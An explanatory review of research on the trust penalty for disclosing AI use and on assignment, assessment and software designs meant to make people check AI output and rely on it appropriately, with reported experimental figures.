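In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report that people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI. Their 13 experiments had more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. A favourable view of technology reduced the effect only slightly. The loss of trust occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, according to the abstract of the full article, *The transparency dilemma*.

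In a later article, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann argue that the penalty arises because a person who discloses AI use seems to be departing from normal practice, putting in less effort and not expressing their own judgement. For example, colleagues may trust a manager less if she says she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, even if the shortlist is good.

This weakens the incentive to be honest. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use, so concealment is a gamble. Let D be the trust lost by disclosing, E the trust lost through exposure, and q the chance of exposure. Concealment costs less on average when

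q × E < D

Suppose disclosing AI use lowers a client's trust in a freelancer by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and being caught hiding it lowers trust by 15. Hiding it then reduces trust less on average if the chance of being caught is below one in three. Freelancers may be especially tempted to hide it because they depend on clients' ratings, as *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) points out.

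Ethical education can add a reason not to lie that this calculation leaves out, since people who value honesty also lose something by lying. But it could backfire if it mainly makes students ashamed of using AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites research in which students who felt guiltier about AI were less willing to openly report using it. That is a correlation, but it suggests that teachers should treat an honest declaration as good conduct, not as an admission of wrongdoing.

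### Will the penalty last?

One reply to Schilke and Reimann is that the disclosure penalty will fade as AI use becomes normal. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found no such penalty in an experiment on code review. It also cites an earlier study by Gai and colleagues in which code reviewers overall penalised AI use, but those who had adopted AI themselves did not (a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations).

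The wording of the disclosure in the 2026 experiment may also have helped. It named a person as the author and AI as a tool, so the person was clearly still responsible for the code. Similarly, none of the AI systems that reviewed research papers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) penalised AI assistance, but all penalised papers that disclosed that AI had done all the work.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that people rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped, and that several attempts to reduce this effect failed. According to the magazine article *The authenticity penalty*, the evidence comes from 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, and 14 of the experiments found a significant penalty. Readers of a story may want to hear from a person, whereas a programmer mainly needs the code to work, so the penalty could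 disappear in some kinds of work and persist in others.

Readers who learn that AI helped with a report have some reason to trust it less, because AI makes mistakes and many people don't check its output. But readers can't tell from "I used AI" whether the writer checked anything. A more specific statement is more useful. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, for instance, disclose that AI arranged their tables and built their data dashboard but did not write the text, so readers know where an AI error could have entered.

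Organisations could also enforce disclosure. Schilke and Reimann suggest that strict enforcement, for instance with AI detectors, can motivate people to comply because they risk being exposed. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), researchers instead paid participants a bonus if their answer about whether they had used AI matched a detector's verdict. This rewards honesty when the detector is right, but a writer wrongly flagged as using AI would earn the bonus only by falsely saying they had used it.

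### Proposals for building habits

Kucukalic Ibrahimovic proposes several routines to make checking a habit, but does not test them. In a weekly "traceability audit", students might pick a few claims from their recent work and trace each to its source. In a crisis simulation, they would deal with unreliable information under pressure, as journalists had to during the 2024 floods in Spain. They would also log the risks they notice and hold sessions to verify material offline.

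*Educación mediática y ciudadanía crítica* (Niño Romero, 2026) recommends debates about ethical dilemmas and projects based on real cases of false news. The article analyses 42 teaching materials, mostly from news organisations' education programmes, but doesn't measure what students did after using them.

A chemistry and citizen science course at Louisiana State University tried requiring students to log every use of AI, including the tool, their purpose and how they thought it had turned out. Garcia Ramos presents the results as exploratory in *Development and introduction of a document disclosing AI-use*. The students reported their own use, so the logs can't show how much went unrecorded.

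| Approach | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Weekly source audits** | Not by Kucukalic Ibrahimovic | – |
| **Crisis simulations** | Not by Kucukalic Ibrahimovic | – |
| **Risk or reflection logs** | A related log of AI use, in one course | Students' own accounts of their AI use |
| **Ethical debates and projects** | Not by Niño Romero | – |
| **Honesty reminders and statements** | Yes, in randomised trials | Less cheating in two trials, no significant effect on exam scores in a third |
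| **Practice in an AI ethics lab** | Yes, in a randomised trial | Better prompts after six weeks, no difference in exam scores |

Any of these routines could become another showcase if students drop it once it no longer earns marks. To find out whether a weekly audit had become a habit, researchers could compare the references that audited and unaudited students submit a term later, in a course that doesn't require an audit.

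## Can assignments and software be designed so that people check?

Redesigned assignments and software can make people more careful with AI output, but most designs researchers have tested did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. These designs change the situation people work in, not what they know or value. For example, a student who never opens a cited source at home may open one if the teacher gives marks for it.

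### Giving marks for checking

A teacher can give students a reason to check a chatbot's claims by marking the checking as well as the essay. Students might hand in a list of the claims they took from the chatbot, the source they opened for each, and whether they kept, corrected or dropped the claim.

*Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) describes an introductory computing course in which students wrote two essays, following set steps for using AI and disclosing its use. Among those who used AI, 93% said they had verified references for the first essay and 95% for the second. Markers saw critical engagement with AI in 81% of the first essays and 77% of the second.

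The researchers note that students may have reported good habits because the assessment emphasised disclosure. Spot checks would give firmer evidence than self-reports. If two of an essay's 20 references don't exist, a marker who looks up five at random has about a 45% chance of finding at least one of them. Students who expect a spot check have a good reason to look up all 20 themselves.

### Correcting flawed AI answers

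Teachers can also give students an AI answer and ask what is wrong with it. Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, compared this with ordinary problem-solving in an algorithms course at Purdue University. They randomly assigned whole study groups, so that students who worked together had the same task, and analysed results for 220 students.

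Each of the six homework assignments ended with a hard problem. For the first three, half of the students solved it, while the others asked ChatGPT-4o for a solution and graded that. The two halves then swapped tasks. The students who graded had to say whether the solution worked and explain any serious mistake. One problem was to build the longest roller coaster from spare parts, and ChatGPT's solutions failed to sort the parts first.

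Grading AI solutions instead of solving the problems made no detectable difference to exam results. On the midterm, the graders averaged 60.7 points out of 101 and the solvers 61.8 (95% confidence interval for the difference: graders 4.8 points lower to 2.6 higher). By the final exam everyone had done both tasks, so comparing the groups' overall scores can only show whether the order of the tasks mattered. One question on that exam needed the same idea as an earlier homework problem. Students who had graded an AI solution to that problem averaged 5.4 out of 15, and those who had solved it themselves averaged 5.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

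The exams tested algorithms, so the experiment doesn't show whether students became better at checking AI. The researchers picked problems that ChatGPT consistently got wrong. A student who assumed that every solution was flawed would nearly always have been right, although they still had to find the flaw to earn marks. Mixing in correct solutions would give students practice at telling the two apart. Dickey and colleagues suggest also asking students to construct a case in which the AI's method fails and then repair the method.

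Computing teachers at a workshop described in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) asked how a handful of teaching assistants could run such assignments for 400 students, how to keep students from having an AI write the critique, and what to do when AI makes hardly any mistakes on introductory topics. As models improve, teachers will probably have to plant more of the errors themselves.

### Records of the work and oral exams

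A record of how students worked can show things that the finished work doesn't. In *Making the Invisible Visible* (2026), software engineering students kept journals of their AI use. One described rejecting a proposal that would have broken the assignment's main requirement. Students were more confident on average about interactions in which they had recorded a check. Checking may have reassured them, but their confidence doesn't show that their conclusions were right.

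Teachers can also question students in person. *The Conversational Exam* (Barba and Stegner, 2026) describes examining 58 engineering students in small groups over two days. The students wrote code live and explained their reasoning, with supervised access to AI. At that pace, a course with 400 students would need about 14 days. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) identifies two recurring limits on oral exams, examiners' time and the need for a script to keep the exams consistent. It also cites a large course in which students' stress fell after their first oral exam.

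An oral exam mainly tests understanding, and a student can explain an argument well even if it contains a false date. But students who expect the examiner to ask where a figure came from have a reason to find out beforehand.

### What MIT's committee recommends

A committee of staff and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent five months studying AI in teaching. In its August report (MIT, 2026), the committee urges teachers to consider oral exams, portfolios of a semester's work, and assignments done at home but discussed in class. It acknowledges that these changes would require more class time and teaching assistants, and raises the question of limiting class sizes.

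It warns against moving everything into supervised exams. Students would have less reason to work on long, difficult problems outside class, and a timed exam leaves little time for careful thought. Students also need time and internet access to check sources, so a timed exam in a room without internet access can't show whether they do it.

The committee suggests that teachers could collect version histories, which show how a document changed as the student worked on it. A history would show if a student finished in minutes something that usually takes hours, but not whether the student had checked the content, since someone can type out a chatbot's false claim slowly. The committee advises against relying on AI detectors, partly because students would respond by using software that disguises AI text.

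The committee also recommends that every course have a clear AI policy and give reasons for it. Its sample policies range from unrestricted use to a complete ban, and include one for courses that require AI. MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026), a letter to teaching staff, repeats this advice and asks them to present the policy in a format that students can easily understand. Under the committee's proposals, students remain responsible for any inaccuracy in what they submit, whether or not AI produced it.

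A study for South Korea's education ministry goes further by recommending that universities set limits on AI use for each assignment, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 쓰는 대학생 늘자⋯학계 "과제·평가 방식 바꿔야"*. Universities would show these limits in the course outline and in the system where students hand in work. Where an assignment allows some AI use, students would also submit a record of which tools they used and for what.

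These recommendations do not come from trials. MIT's committee drew mainly on surveys, meetings and its members' experience, and its main concern was that students would stop learning, not that they would hand in errors. Clear limits should reduce confusion about the rules, but a student who follows them can still submit a false reference. A policy would address checking more directly if it required students to open each source they find with AI.

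### How software is supposed to help

Software can step in at the moment when someone receives an AI answer. Designers have tried several measures.

| Measure | What the user sees | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Answering first** | The AI's answer only after giving their own | Gives the user something to compare it with |
| **Uncertainty** | Highlighted words, or phrases such as "I'm not sure" | Directs attention to the doubtful parts |
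| **Sources** | Links to supporting pages | Makes a check quicker |
| **Explanations** | Reasons for the answer | Lets the user look for flaws in the reasoning |
| **Warnings** | A reminder that AI makes mistakes | Makes the user more doubtful in general |
| **Prompts to reflect** | A question to answer before continuing | Interrupts the habit of accepting |

Before chatbots, medicine and aviation used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to force people to stop and think, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Buçinca and colleagues later tried such measures with AI suggestions about nutrition. The measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating.

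Vasconcelos and colleagues ran another early experiment, using mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking the AI's advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it, according to Welzel and Vincent. This fits the earlier calculation of when a check is worthwhile. The experiments gave people short suggestions that were either right or wrong, whereas a chatbot may produce several pages that mix right and wrong claims.

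### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of explanations and sources on 308 US adults. Participants answered difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. They saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three source links, both, or neither.

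| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right or rejected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| **Explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| **Sources** | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| **Both** | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, whereas sources helped them tell the two apart. But even with sources, people made good decisions only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

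The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people got wrong without help, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. The low scores therefore don't show how people would do on ordinary questions.

Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Another 45 clicked on links in all four tasks that offered them. Forty-five participants wrote that they disagreed with Theta's answer because it conflicted with a source. Others took the presence of links as a sign that the answer was credible, which would make them more likely to accept a wrong answer that had links.

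All the links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages, which tended to be accurate. Links in everyday use may help less, because Onweller and colleagues found that pages cited by AI research tools often didn't support the claims they were cited for.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, or roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three explanations had contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. Still, people accepted most of the answers with contradictory explanations, even though they could have spotted the problem without opening a link.

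### A comparison of three measures

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three measures with ordinary AI advice in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again, and they received small bonuses for good answers. The advice on the logic questions was right about half the time.

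One group saw a standing disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For a second group, the software highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. A third group saw advice that only implied the answer. On a logic question, the advice gave reasons for one option without naming it, and on a question about a jar, it left out the last step of the calculation.

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own. As before, d′ measures how well they told right advice from wrong.

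| Measure | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| **Disclaimer** | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| **Highlighted uncertainty** | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| **Implied answer** | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced overreliance. People in those groups also followed correct advice less often, although these drops could be due to chance. Payment and feedback had made people more selective in the puzzle experiment, but highlighting seems mostly to have made them less willing to follow advice in general.

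Overreliance can fall while decisions get worse. Suppose an AI disagrees with a user 100 times and is right in 80 of those cases. At the rates above, a user without highlighting would follow 53 of the 80 right answers and reject 9 of the 20 wrong ones, making 62 good decisions. With highlighting, the user would follow 42 right answers and reject 12 wrong ones, making 54 good decisions. Overreliance would fall from 56% to 38%, but underreliance would rise from 34% to 48%.

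Whether highlighting helps depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the user. At 50%, highlighting would increase the share of good decisions from 55% to 57%, but above about 56%, it would reduce that share. People might behave differently with a more reliable AI, so these figures illustrate the trade-off and don't predict how a real product would perform.

The disclaimer was the only measure that significantly improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons across both tasks, so one positive result could easily be due to chance. A review by Blanchard and colleagues also gives little reason to expect much from disclaimers, since general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covered.

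None of the measures improved appropriate reliance on the jar questions. With an implied answer, the share of people who moved their estimate at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Some people may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the trouble.

Everyone in the experiment, including the group given none of the three measures, had to answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a way of making people think first. The results therefore show what each measure added to answering first, not what it would do for someone who goes straight to a chatbot.

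### Tools for writing

Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people five workplace writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Because open-ended writing is hard to score, they planted errors in three of the drafts. Before making a final decision on a draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some had no prompt.

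Overreliance was lowest among those asked about assumptions and highest among those asked "what if" questions. These two groups differed statistically significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group without a prompt. These results are too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance."

A second analysis, which accounted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It reverses the entire order of the four groups, ranking the group asked about assumptions as the least accurate, whereas the simple percentages rank it as the most accurate. It also reverses the finding on whether drafts with errors were harder to judge. The analysis may have scored accuracy backwards. If so, it would support asking about assumptions, but as published it can't establish whether those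 questions improve accuracy.

Other experiments measured how much AI text people used without assessing its accuracy. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, asked 149 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as their favourite food or holiday. Some first saw a chart of values attributed to the AI, on subjects such as religion and trust. Seeing the chart reduced the AI-written share of their essays by an average of 20%. Since an essay about a favourite holiday has no correct version, this result shows a fall in reliance but can't show a fall in overreliance.

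Welzel and Vincent measured how much their 47 participants borrowed from AI suggestions, then built an editor that shows writers, as they type, how closely their text resembles the AI's. Only four students tried it. It seemed to make them more aware of what they were borrowing, but it can't show whether the borrowed material is true. In *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026), students who had used another such tool in class said in interviews that they filtered and revised its suggestions and checked information that seemed unreliable.

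### Friction, habit and what happens without the prompt

People often dislike measures meant to reduce overreliance. In the three-measure comparison, participants rated the AI's advice as less helpful with each measure than without any. Those given implied answers also took much longer. In the writing experiment, people found the "what if" questions more helpful than the questions about assumptions, although the "what if" questions were associated with more overreliance. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction could easily pick one that does less to prevent overreliance.

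Supporters of such designs can reply that preventing some mistakes is worth the inconvenience. Bo and colleagues argue that the right balance depends on the task, and that accepting an error may be especially harmful in medicine or law. In the worked example, highlighting kept the user from following about 4 wrong answers but also led them to reject about 11 right ones. That would be worthwhile if following a wrong answer did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could well be true for a false citation in a court filing but not for poor word choice in an email.

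Some measures are not burdensome. The disclaimer added little time, and Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in mental effort between their groups. The chart of values appeared before people started writing, so it didn't interrupt them.

Repetition is a more serious problem for a standing disclaimer. People learn to ignore an alarm that keeps sounding for no reason, which researchers call alarm fatigue. The experiment gave each person only four questions, too few to show whether people would start to ignore the disclaimer. Bo and colleagues suggest varying the message or showing it only where errors are especially common.

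More specific warnings might also hold people's attention better. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three areas. But someone has to identify the weak points first and update the descriptions as the AI changes.

A person who checks when prompted may stop when the prompt disappears. The experiments with disclaimers, highlighting and questions about a plan didn't test this. A prompt built permanently into a tool could help people without teaching them to check, just as a spelling checker helps people who never learn to spell, but only while they keep using that tool. Ghosh and colleagues also cite designs that withhold part of an explanation or contrast the AI's choice with an alternative. In some cases, these designs supported longer-term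 learning.

Another option is to have someone else check the content before people receive it. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of a university course, favours this for AI-generated study materials. One tutor's check can serve the whole class, and the tutor knows the subject better than the students. The tutor might become careless too, so the researchers recommend recording how long each check takes and how many changes it leads to. If both numbers keep falling, the tutor may have started approving the AI's work without reading it properly, or the AI may have improved. Planting a few errors and seeing whether the tutor catches them would help the university find out which.
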